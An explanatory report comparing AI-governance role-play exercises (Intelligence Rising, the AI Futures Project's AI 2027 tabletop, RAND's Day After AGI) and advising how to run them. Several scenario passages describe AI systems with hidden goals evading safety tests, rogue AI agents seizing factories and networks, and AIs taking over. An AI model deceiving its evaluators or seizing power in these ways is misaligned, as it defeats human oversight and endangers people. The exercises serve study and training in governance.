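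Role play can affect people's feelings and even their habits. Armstrong describes a 1965 experiment in which smokers played patients talking with a doctor. They became emotional and smoked less over the long term. The danger in their role play was real, but a game about transformative AI could make players feel just as strongly about a future that never arrives. They could not tell whether that future will happen from how plausible it feels, which is why some people would call the effect persuasion.

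The feeling may also be weaker than the designers hope. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had spent years narrating rapid AI progress to others, but they admit that they were emotionally unprepared when they saw it in a released product. They could adjust their plans quickly once they thought it through, so the games may have helped them reason about the change even though it still shocked them.

Many AI researchers, unlike the general public, follow technical progress closely and don't need a game to convince them that next year's models will be better. They may find it harder to believe that a government would take over their company or that a rival state would sabotage its servers. The political events in a scenario therefore probably teach laboratory staff and doctoral students more than the technical ones do, and a facilitator with limited time should give the political events priority.

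### Discussing speculative matters openly

Some ideas are awkward to raise at work. A laboratory employee who asks whether the company would hide a dangerous breakthrough may seem disloyal, and a doctoral student who talks about superintelligence in front of a sceptical supervisor may seem unserious. In a role play, the employee can play a chief executive who decides to hide the breakthrough, and colleagues can discuss the decision without assuming it reflects the employee's own opinion.

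*Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025), a review of how different disciplines think about the future, argues that simulations, games and focus groups can serve as "safe spaces" in which planners test responses and challenge assumptions without immediate real-world consequences. Since this includes focus groups, a well-run discussion might offer the same benefit without role play. The review grew out of two workshops at the University of Southampton and isn't about AI exercises. It gives a plausible reason to use games but doesn't measure how freely people speak in them.

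Avin and colleagues cite work on policy games which found that role play can counter groupthink, where people discuss only options that are easy to carry out or politically acceptable. A team playing an opponent has an incentive to look for options that everyone else has ignored.

Neither benefit is automatic in a workplace or university. If the head of the laboratory is in the room, junior staff may worry about how they come across even when they are playing a role. Participants are more likely to speak frankly when they don't report to one another, which is a reason to leave supervisors out of sessions for doctoral students.

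### Which problems suit role play

These benefits depend on the subject. Avin and colleagues take three conditions from the policy scholar Edward Parson, who says a problem suits role play if its main outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the available choices are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict.

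Much of AI governance meets Parson's conditions. Whether a company publishes its research affects what its competitors build, which affects what governments fear and regulate. Even experts would struggle to list the options, because nobody has yet negotiated a treaty on AI as capable as a human researcher. Many organisations would also have to cooperate. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experience, the best outcomes in the game come from treaties with rigorous verification, which both states and companies would have to accept.

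Armstrong's two conditions are more open to dispute. Competing companies and rival states clearly have conflicting interests, but they also share an interest in avoiding accidents, and a game built around a race may exaggerate the conflict. Whether to expect large changes depends on how fast AI will progress, and experts disagree about that. If AI changes society gradually, policymakers could learn much from comparable technologies and would have less need to act out an unfamiliar future. The designers chose fast change as a premise, so a session can't settle how fast AI will progress.

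Armstrong's third condition, which Avin and colleagues leave out of their list, is that role play works better when only a few parties interact, and best when there are two. He says that with many parties, it is hard to make the role play resemble the real situation. His example is a mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students represent states, interest groups and politicians to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. In the 12 cases where there were also opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times.

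This is a problem for AI governance, because Parson's third condition requires many organisations while Armstrong's requires few. Intelligence Rising avoids this conflict by using four teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a few companies, and the states that govern them, have most of the power over AI. In the early free-form games, they tried adding parties that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its development. These parties had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. But a facilitator decided what those players' actions achieved, so the result may partly reflect the facilitator's view of who matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves think a full-scale war game with many more actors would be worthwhile.

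The conditions are more useful for choosing topics within AI governance than for judging the whole field. They fit questions such as whether to release a model when a competitor is about to release a similar one, or how a state might respond to a secret project abroad. A researcher who needs to know what a law requires a developer to report, how an evaluation works, or which body enforces an agreement should read instead, because those answers can be written down.

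### What studies of simulation games add

The conflict experiments compared ways of making predictions. The closest large body of research on learning concerns simulation games in workplace training. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) pooled 65 studies with 6,476 trainees. Trainees who used the games scored 11% higher on factual knowledge, 14% higher on knowledge of how to do things and 9% higher on retention than trainees who didn't. The biggest difference was in trainees' confidence in their ability to perform the task (self-efficacy), which was 20% higher.

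These averages combine studies whose comparison group received other instruction with studies whose comparison group received no training, so they don't measure the advantage of playing over reading. Almost any competent teaching should work better than none. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011), a large review of medical training, has the same problem because it compared simulation with no intervention. That comparison can show whether simulation is useful, but not whether students would have learned as much from a textbook.

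The results depended heavily on what the comparison group did. Sitzmann found that trainees who were taught actively without the game learned more than trainees who used it. This suggests that the benefit comes largely from making decisions and applying knowledge, which people can also do without a game. For a doctoral programme, the right comparison for a scenario exercise is therefore a demanding seminar in which students write a policy proposal, defend it and revise it after criticism. Comparing the exercise only with silent reading would exaggerate its benefit.

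The results apply only loosely to AI researchers. The games in Sitzmann's analysis ran on personal computers and covered work-related skills, for which an instructor can usually say whether a trainee's answer is right. Nobody can mark a player's answer to how the United States should respond to a Chinese superintelligence project. The gain in confidence is also less clearly a benefit. A researcher who becomes confident about geopolitics after four hours with ten colleagues may just be overconfident, whereas a pilot who gains confidence on an accurate simulator has good reason for it.

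Games and Learning quotes Sitzmann's conclusion that trainees learned most when the games were part of a wider programme of instruction and when they could play as often as they liked. Fitting an exercise into a course is quite easy, but unlimited play is unrealistic if the exercise needs a trained facilitator and a full group. In a magazine article for trainers, Sitzmann (2010) also advises them to work out what their trainees need before deciding which features a game should have.

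### When to assign reading, play or both

The designers' experience supports doing some reading first. Avin and colleagues noticed in their early structured games that everyone got more out of the session when players already knew more about AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it. This was an unmeasured impression from a small number of games. In the experiments on real disputes, students with no special knowledge played the parties well enough to beat specialists, but they had a short description containing what they needed and a list of possible decisions. Players in Intelligence Rising have to think of their own actions, and someone who has never heard of export controls is unlikely to propose them.

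Most groups of AI researchers would probably do best with both, reading a little before the session and more afterwards. The preparation should concentrate on what the group doesn't know. Doctoral students in machine learning can usually skip the introduction to neural networks and read instead about how a law gets made, what a company's board can do and why the United States and China distrust each other. Two or three short texts are more realistic than a full syllabus, since some participants won't read even those. Avin and colleagues report that many early players wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies they had met in the game. A teacher can therefore assign the harder readings after the session, when students have questions of their own.

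Reading without an exercise makes sense if the aim is to learn facts or rules, if the group needs to cover many topics, or if nobody with enough knowledge is available to facilitate. A badly informed facilitator could do harm, because players have less chance to check a claim made during a game than one in an article. A researcher who has never studied AI governance and has only four hours for it would also do better to spend them reading.

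An exercise without assigned reading suits a group that already knows the subject, such as a laboratory's policy staff and some senior researchers. They may have read the same papers and still disagree about what a competitor would do if their laboratory announced a pause. Another paper is unlikely to settle that disagreement, and they could learn more if half of them played the competitor.

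## Choosing the format

A group planning an exercise has to choose how long it should last and how many rules it should have. These choices affect what the players can learn and who can run the session.

### How long to play

The decision game is the format that takes the least time and work. A dozen people might spend an hour or two on a question such as whether a company should tell the government that someone has stolen its model. The organiser needs a clear prompt and somebody to lead the discussion, but doesn't have to work out what would happen after the decision. A teacher who knows the subject could probably prepare one in a day or two. The players find out where they disagree, but not how anyone else would respond to their decision.

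A tabletop exercise can show players how others might respond to their decisions. For example, if the team playing a company hides a theft, the team playing the government may discover it in the next round and take over the company's data centres. An exercise usually takes two to four hours and needs a facilitator to decide what each action achieves and keep the session on time. One skilled facilitator can manage a small group, but a second is useful once players start negotiating in separate groups.

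Most of the preparation for a tabletop exercise goes into designing it, which is a good reason to use an existing one. A group that books Intelligence Rising needs only a facilitator, a room and an afternoon, because its designers have already spent years on the rules.

A war game of a week or more allows far more detail. Separate teams could play the company's security staff, its board, the intelligence agencies and the press, and the players might learn that the board hears about the theft two days after the press does. But such a game takes a year or more to plan and needs enough staff to write events and keep track of every team. It also takes a lot of the players' time. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises about AGI, counts more than 1,400 player hours across 52 two-hour sessions, or about 27 per session. One war game with 35 people playing eight hours a day for five days would take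 about as much time as all 52 sessions.

Short sessions are usually a better use of training time than a week-long war game, because a cohort that plays a tabletop exercise three times sees three different races instead of one in detail. A war game makes more sense for a government or company that already has a detailed plan and wants to find out where it fails.

### Free-form or structured play

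In a free-form role play, a player who wants to bribe a rival's chief scientist can say so, and the facilitator has to decide what happens. The group may explore something the designers never thought of. In a structured game, the rules limit how much each team can attempt and specify how the facilitator decides the outcome, so someone with less expertise can run the session.

A programme that runs an exercise every year has another reason to prefer rules, because they make it easier to compare cohorts. If one cohort's game ends in a treaty and the next cohort's ends in war under the same rules, the teacher can look for the decisions and dice rolls that made the difference. In free-form play, the outcomes may differ only because the facilitator was gloomier the second time.

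Rules take time to learn, and people who already know them have an advantage. In one session of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher ran, an experienced player in charge of China put large resources into secret moves from the start, while other players were still learning how their actions worked. China built up a powerful cyber advantage even though its dice rolls failed in the first two rounds. A newcomer might have drawn conclusions about China from this result, which was at least partly due to the player's experience with the game.

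Some games fall between the two styles. *AGI development role-playing game*, a post by someone who had enjoyed Intelligence Rising and wanted others to try it, describes an unofficial, lighter version for 8 to 20 players and one to three "game makers", who act as facilitators. The post mentions four groups but lists five: the usual two governments and two companies, plus the AI alignment community (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The game makers give each group secret goals, resources and weaknesses, which should resemble those of its real counterpart.

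The game has five rounds, each representing three years. Groups spend 20 minutes making arrangements with one another, and each may tell the game makers about one private action. The groups then have ten minutes to announce up to two public actions each. The game makers can take another five to ten minutes to write the next round's five to eight developments. With five groups, they may have to work out the consequences of 15 actions in that time. A student society could run this version without hiring anyone, but it would need a quick and well-informed game maker.

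Designers can also fix the events and leave the players' actions free. In RAND's exercises, the players may recommend whatever they like, but the second half of the crisis is already written. This makes it easy to compare groups, because they all face the same problem, but the players never see their recommendations succeed or fail.

### Online or in person

Some groups have used the online version of Intelligence Rising while together in one room. CSER lists the online and tabletop role-play games as separate versions for different audiences. An organiser therefore has to decide separately whether to use software and whether to bring people together.

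Meeting in person probably makes bargaining easier, since a player can interrupt, read a face or pull someone aside. It also makes secrets harder to keep. If the Chinese government's team walks over to Tencent's table, everyone can see it, and the American team will guess why. In a remote game, two players can exchange private messages without anybody noticing. This is closer to how governments hide their dealings, but it gives the other teams fewer clues and makes the session harder for the facilitator to follow.

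Remote play also widens the choice of players. A British cohort could include a researcher in Beijing or Singapore who would not fly in for an afternoon, and who might correct the others' guesses about how Asian governments behave. A group that already works in one building should probably meet there, so that the players can continue the discussion over lunch, and use phones or laptops for the secret actions.

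### The AI Futures Project exercise

The exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, begins in April 2027 of that forecast. An American company has just built an AI that is better at coding than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. According to the project's *About Us* page, this is the last period in the forecast that is close to a robust prediction. The project thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before an AI can do the work of a research engineer, but will consider extreme moves after April 2027.

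Starting so late brings players to the hardest decisions quickly, but it rules out some earlier ones. They cannot try to prevent the theft, for example, because it has already happened.

The roles include the US government, China, the leading AI company's management and its safety team, and the press and public. In the session Adler describes, each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. A four-hour session therefore has time for at most eight rounds, and probably fewer after the briefing and discussion, so it covers about one or two years. A facilitator guides the players as they decide how to respond to AI progress, which follows a pace set by the forecast.

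One participant plays the AI, as Adler did, and rolls dice to determine its goals. These may be what its developers intended, something quite different, or a combination of the two. The people playing the company then have to decide how far to trust the AI, and their safety tests may not reveal its goals. Intelligence Rising has no comparable role among its four teams, so a group interested mainly in how an AI might deceive or manipulate people will get more from this exercise.

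The exercise works for 8 to 14 people. Groups can fill in a form to run it themselves or to have the AI Futures Project run it for them. The project reports more than 30 runs, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. This claim about frontier laboratories is more specific than CSER's, but it comes from the organisers, who don't say how many researchers took part or whether their employers were involved.

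Local groups also offer the exercise. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertises a version in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. It begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee, and continues month by month. The start date is later than in the original scenario, presumably so that the exercise still begins in the future.

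Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war. These results are not estimates of probability, because every run starts with a stolen model and with AI already speeding up research.

### Changing one assumption

The organisers sometimes change how cautious and capable one of the governments is. A participant who played two of these variants described how differently they ended.

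In the first variant, the US administration was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects a real administration to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as the group expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

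The participant's explanation is based on what each government can do without a deal. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, while accepting some risk that AI takes over. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China makes the proposal, the United States has much less reason to agree, because it has more computing power and international influence. Even if China made its own AI safe, it would still be in danger from an American company that didn't care about the risk.

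This is plausible, but two games can't establish it. The AI player draws goals for each game, so the AI's goals may have differed between the two sessions, as well as the character of one government. In the China game, the AI was very keen to gain power, within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. A friendlier AI might have produced a different ending. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, thought China could have played more aggressively. The participant noted that China had little time to act, since the scenario starts about nine months before superintelligence.

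A teacher could still use the comparison. Students who had played both variants could debate whether the ending depended on the balance of power, the AI's goals or one player's timidity, then run a third game to test their answer.

The China game also had a consequence that few designers would have written a rule for. Missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, then mattered even more, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the computing power that remained.

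Another researcher, replying to the account, questioned whether one player could represent AI. Developers and users give copies of the same model different instructions, so there might be thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. An organiser answered that the game had included many groups of AIs with separate goals, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. On this view, it is reasonable to model one to four main groups and treat the rest as minor. This assumes that computing power stays as concentrated as it was in the game, and participants could change that assumption too.

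### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises simulate a single crisis instead of a race. Its researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to particular incidents, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for most of them beforehand. They want to know what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for ten to sixteen people, with no preparation. In the reported sessions, the players formed the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of American departments and agencies agree on advice for the president. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't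 have to imitate anyone who has held it.

An expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. Then the scenario advances, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Throughout the session, a notetaker records which questions the group's decisions depended on and which capabilities and plans it wanted.

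The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. They have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

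In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so the players asked for a faster way to identify attackers. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

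By the second turn, every group wanted international cooperation and a way to counterattack. The players suggested backup systems for essential services and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone network, so the government would need another way to communicate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

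Some of these findings follow closely from the design, since a group that doesn't know who attacked it will say that it needs to find out. The detail about why this matters is more useful, because it shows that a wrong guess could lead the government to threaten the country whose help it needs most. Whether any of the proposed capabilities would work remains open. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some of them to players in later runs to see how much they help, which would be a better test than asking players what they want.

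The players were also less senior than the setting suggests. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at principal level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single government participant and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues list no company staff among the players, though Girven says technologists and industry leaders have taken part in the wider series.

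*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true before they could decide much else.

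They disagreed for identifiable reasons. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This is one of the most useful findings in the series for training, because a facilitator can ask each player which belief is behind their advice and what evidence would change it.

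*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the latest of these three reports, is about biological weapons. It covers ten sessions with 119 participants, which began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The virus caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

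These reports cover 20 runs of three scenarios. Girven's 52 runs covered nine scenarios, and RAND now claims "hundreds" of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. The number of runs shows that two-hour sessions without homework are easy to repeat with busy people, but it isn't evidence that players become better at handling a crisis.

### Comparing the three designs

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Day After AGI |
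|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How might states and companies behave in a long race towards RTAI? | What happens once AI greatly speeds up AI research? | What would American officials need in an AI crisis? |
| Time covered | 10 to 14 years | Probably one or two years | One crisis, lasting about a week in Robot Insurgency |
| Roles | Two governments and two technology companies | Governments, an AI company, its safety team, press and public, and the AI | Members of the Principals Committee |
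| Length | About 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Source of outcomes | Rules, dice and a facilitator | Players' choices, a facilitator and a forecast, with dice for the AI's goals | A scenario written in advance |

The designs also differ in whether anyone opposes the players. In Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, rivals respond to what a team does. Members of a RAND committee may argue with each other, but nobody plays China or the rogue AI, so the players can only guess how either would respond. In the experiments on role play, people guessed such reactions badly. RAND's format is therefore better for discovering what a government would need to know than for learning how a rival might react.

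### A first-year PhD cohort of twelve

For twelve first-year doctoral students in AI, the structured version of Intelligence Rising is the best choice of the three. They can form four teams of three, small enough that everyone has to take part in the decisions. The game covers about a decade, including the end of their doctorates and the start of their careers. They would also have to make choices about regulation, secrecy and military use from the beginning, when those choices can still affect the rest of the game.

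The AI Futures exercise would also suit a group of this size, and many technical students would enjoy playing the AI. But it starts after most of the early choices have been made, and it builds on one forecast of very fast progress that newcomers may not know how to question. It would work better in the second year, once students have read some of the arguments against that forecast. A RAND exercise would put the students in cabinet posts they know little about. The discussion could still be lively, but it would depend heavily on the expert briefing.

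The cohort should play in person, and the programme should keep the same rules from year to year so it can compare results. The main obstacle may be money, since all seven university courses in the 43 games paid for their sessions. A programme that can't afford this could use the lighter version described above, if it has a lecturer who knows AI policy well enough to judge the outcomes.

### A laboratory policy team of eight

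A policy team already knows how governments and AI companies work, so it needs less of a broad introduction. Its members are more likely to disagree about what a particular government or competitor would do next. The AI Futures exercise suits that question because it gives the company's management and its safety team separate roles and makes both deal with governments over a period of months. Looser rules are also less of a problem with experienced players, who can object when the facilitator accepts something implausible.

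The team may also benefit from practising a company's decisions, not only a government's. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society can do about the risks of AI. It notes that private firms carry out most frontier research and that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time.

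The AI Futures exercise requires at least eight players, so one absence would be a problem for a team of eight. The team should invite two or three outsiders, preferably including a former official who can play a government from experience. It should also have some of its own members play China or a competitor, since they probably already defend their employer's position often at work. If everyone is free for a second afternoon, they could play again with one government more cautious.

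A team with only two hours should use RAND's Two Moonshots scenario instead. A team of eight would need at least two guests to meet RAND's minimum of ten. The staff would play the government when a company asks it for help, and would have to decide what evidence they would want before believing that the company had built AGI.

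## Preparing and running a session

After choosing Intelligence Rising, an organiser has to decide what the session is for. Avin and colleagues treat this as the first task in planning any game, because a game for training people needs different handling from one for exploring possible futures. If the aim is to practise negotiation, for example, the facilitator can let promising treaty talks run over and shorten another part of the session.

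Sixteen specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing mattered most, and they did not endorse realism as essential. The finding comes from an earlier study that Epstein co-wrote and cites in his preprint *Thumb on the scale* (2026). An organiser with little money should therefore pay for a good facilitator before maps or mock news broadcasts.

### Recruiting and briefing the players

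Eight to twelve players make four teams of two or three. In the first structured game, each government team had a president and a defence chief. Larger groups can add another company. The choice of companies has changed since the early games, and Axios mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as typical teams.

For training, it makes sense to put some players in roles far from their own jobs. A laboratory researcher will probably learn more from playing a defence secretary than a laboratory head. But each team needs at least one person who knows roughly what its government or company can do. If only one player has played before, the organiser should avoid giving that person a team with strong secret options, because newcomers will still be learning the rules.

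Avin and colleagues tried several ways of preparing players. In the free-form years they met players individually, which suits a group of four but would take the facilitator three to six hours for twelve players. They also tried describing the available roles and asking players to do their own background reading. For the structured game, they wrote a sheet on each organisation and each character. Sheets take the least time for a cohort, and a good character sheet should cover what the person wants, what they can order others to do and who can stop them.

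Players also need to know how to play their roles. The designers ask them to pursue their character's goals within real-world constraints, and to add details to the imagined world where they can. This can be hard to do consistently. A player on the American team in one online session later admitted to switching between imitating a real administration and playing an idealist in the White House. The facilitator can ask "would this person really do that?" early enough for the answer to change how someone plays.

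The Intelligence Rising briefing slides give teams ten minutes at the start of the first turn to get into character, go to their "headquarters" and agree on a strategy. Before that, the facilitator should use part of the briefing to walk everyone through one secret action, because secrecy is the rule new players are most likely to get wrong.

### What happens in a turn

The designers have published the game's main mechanisms but not its complete rules. Details differ between versions, but the order of a turn is fairly similar. Teams negotiate, choose policy actions and assign their researchers. The facilitator then works out the results and describes the new state of the world.

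Teams can promise each other anything during negotiation, but they then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. A company that has agreed to stop a dangerous project must therefore decide whether to keep its word before it knows whether its rival has stopped too.

In the online session just mentioned, the American and Chinese teams were rushing to finish a treaty before the turn ended. The player posting the second draft left out a line in which China promised not to hack, and the American player signed without noticing. A facilitator who doesn't want a missing line to decide the game can read the final text aloud before anyone signs.

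Each team then chooses two *policy actions*, which can be almost anything its government or company could attempt. At least one must be public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the limit of two creates "an attention economy", since a team always faces more problems than it can act on. In the same online session, the American team had already used both actions when it realised that Alphabet had started a more dangerous project than the one they had agreed on. The player couldn't think of a response in the roughly two minutes available.

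The other half of a team's decision is what to do with its *talent*, the game's word for AI researchers. Each team must assign all of its talent every turn, either to basic research or to applications of research it has already completed. Three sample cards from the first level of language technology show the choice:

- The paper on a general language model gives its team one more point of talent, because good research attracts researchers.
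- A product that continues a user's text earns one point of budget.
- Automated propaganda, which the game classes as a capability, adds one point of soft power.

A company may run out of money if it only publishes, and it will fall behind in research if it only sells products. Governments also have talent and can be tempted by the propaganda card.

The exercise measures a developer's strength by its talent, which was sensible in 2019, when the designers saw top researchers gathering at DeepMind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now consider computing power the dominant cause of inequality between developers. Players from a frontier laboratory will quickly notice that the exercise doesn't reflect this. The facilitator can tell them to think of a point of talent as a research group and the computers it needs.

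In the first structured game, the technology tree was a chart of many boxes. The online version replaced it with two lanes of increasing levels. One lane covers AI that uses language and models the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in more and more complex environments. The fourth level of the tree leads to the game's two forms of RTAI: CAIS and AGI, which in the game means a system that pursues its own goals.

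Players learn from the tree that they can often see a dangerous capability coming a level or two before anyone has it. The tree can also mislead them, because real researchers can't look up which capabilities come next. The lower levels are also out of date, since companies already sell what the first language cards describe. A facilitator running the game now should consider starting the teams at a higher level.

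Teams can keep either their research or one of their policy actions secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. This teaches players how little a government may know about a rival's laboratory and gives them a reason to ask for inspections when they negotiate.

The turn ends with the *world update*, in which the facilitator retells the results as a short story about the past two years. The story should include people and companies that nobody plays. In the online session, the four teams agreed to stop most research on more powerful AI and expected this to halt the race, but the facilitator then explained that companies outside the agreement were still working. The teams had not accounted for anyone who wasn't playing, and negotiators of a real treaty could easily make the same mistake.

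### Scores, treaties and endings

Each team has four scores that describe what it can do. *Hard power* is military force, and *soft power* covers persuasion, lawmaking and influence over events. A team uses *cyber power* to hack others or defend itself, and its *budget* to hire researchers or raise the other three scores. The scores show trade-offs to people who would otherwise assume that a superpower can do everything at once. But they are very coarse, since a country with excellent spies and badly protected hospitals gets a single cyber score.

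*Global stability* is a number that all the teams share, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. It developed from "world chaos", a score in the first structured game that rose when AI did harm and when excitement about AI distracted governments from problems such as inequality or climate change. *Concerns* are bad consequences of particular AI applications, written in advance, which players can try to reduce with their actions. For example, a company may collect the profit from a product while a government has to spend an action on the resulting unemployment. If nobody deals with the concerns, stability can keep falling.

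Each turn covers two years, so an American presidential election comes up every second turn. A new president may inherit a treaty that the last one signed, which should make the other teams ask whether an agreement depends on one leader's goodwill. The facilitator needs to tell the American players which party they now represent and how the new president differs from the last, or they will carry on as before.

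Once players sign a treaty, the facilitator also has to check whether any signatory is secretly breaking it and whether the others notice. A violation is easy to identify when a team has written down a secret action that breaks the treaty. Whether the others detect it is harder to judge, because that depends on what the treaty allows inspectors to see. A treaty with regular inspections should give the other side a better chance of catching a violation than one based on trust, and the players should know this while they are drafting it.

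According to the slides, a team wins by safely developing AGI or CAIS, or by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if a team develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety measures.

These conditions push players towards conflict, because the slides list no shared victory. In the online session, China's cyber score rose so high that China threatened to win. To keep the game going, the American team let Alphabet break the research treaty that the United States had led the others to sign. The American player later regretted this, because they realised that a Chinese victory was better than everyone losing, and wanted a version in which all the teams could win together. An organiser who wants to teach cooperation should seriously consider adding a shared victory.

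The last check is whether a new RTAI is safe. Players can improve their chances by doing safety research beforehand. In the online session, China spent years testing its system before deploying it. The facilitator then rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was in China's favour.

Suppose each RTAI system has a 0.7 chance of being safe. If three teams deploy in the same turn and their risks are independent, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so a disaster is about twice as likely as not. Even if each team raised its chance to 0.9, three deployments (0.729) would be only slightly safer than one at 0.7. But the risks may not be independent. If all three teams rely on the same safety method, their systems could succeed or fail together, and the combined chance would be closer to 0.7. Showing players this calculation before the final turns gives them a better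 reason to negotiate than a general warning about races would.

### One turn with numbers

The following turn is illustrative. It uses the designers' rules that a die succeeds on a 5 or 6 and that a research project gets one die per point of talent. It also assumes that a policy action gets one die for each point of power or budget behind it, that one success is enough, and that the points aren't used up.

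The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that every die fails. Each die fails with probability 2/3, so three dice all fail with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 19/27, or about 70%.

The game began in 2027 and is now in its third turn, which covers 2031 and 2032. Global stability is 6. China has the highest cyber score, 6, followed by the United States with 4. During the negotiation, the two governments sign an agreement not to hack each other's companies. Then all four teams write down their moves.

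| Team | Move | Dice | Chance | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Persuade allies to join the agreement | 3 | 70% | 1, 5, 2: succeeds |
| United States | Check whether China is keeping it (secret) | 2 | 56% | 3, 4: fails |
| United States | Research on AI safety | 1 | 33% | 2: fails |
| China | Retrain workers who lost their jobs to AI | 2 | 56% | 6, 3: succeeds |
| China | Steal Alphabet's newest model (secret) | 4 | 80% | 6, 1, 2, 2: succeeds |
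| China | Build a military planning system | 2 | 56% | 4, 4: fails |
| Alphabet | Advertise for researchers | 2 | 56% | 5, 1: succeeds |
| Alphabet | Lobby against a licensing law | 1 | 33% | 3: fails |
| Alphabet | Research the third language level | 3 | 70% | 2, 5, 3: succeeds |
| Alphabet | Build an automated office assistant | 2 | 56% | 1, 4: fails |
| Tencent | Expand in Southeast Asia | 2 | 56% | 4, 2: fails |
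| Tencent | Ask Beijing for more computers | 1 | 33% | 6: succeeds |
| Tencent | Build a delivery robot | 2 | 56% | 5, 2: succeeds |

Alphabet could have put all five points of talent into the language research, which would have raised its chance of success from 70% to 87%. It gave up those 17 percentage points for a 56% chance of a new product, the sort of choice a real laboratory head has to defend to the board.

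The dice show that China stole a model from Alphabet, but not which one. Alphabet reached the third language level during the same two years, so China might have the new model or the previous one. The facilitator decides that the spies stayed in Alphabet's network long enough to take the new one, and tells China privately. The stolen model also adds a point to China's cyber score, which is now 7, three more than America's. If the gap lasts for a full turn, China wins. The other teams need a fair chance to respond, so the facilitator shows everyone the new score, but not the reason for it.

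The United States learns only that it found no violation. Suppose its players had thought there was a 50% chance that China would cheat. Their check would have caught cheating 5 times in 9 and would never have accused an honest partner. After finding nothing, they should still think the chance that China is cheating is 4 in 13, or about 31%. Many players will treat the result as proof that China is honest, and the facilitator shouldn't correct them until the debrief.

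In the world update, Alphabet's new model makes fraud much easier. This adds a concern, and stability drops to 5. The facilitator then rolls a die for the 2032 election. A roll of 1 to 3 keeps the governing party in power, and 4 to 6 replaces it. The result is a 5. The new president campaigned against the no-hacking agreement, so the American team begins the fourth turn by deciding whether to keep an agreement that China has already broken.

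### The time budget

If the briefing and debrief together take one hour of a four-hour session, three hours are left for play, enough for six 30-minute turns. The slides also give about half an hour a round, for four to six rounds. Six turns cover twelve years. Covering fourteen requires a seventh turn, which shortens each turn to about 26 minutes.

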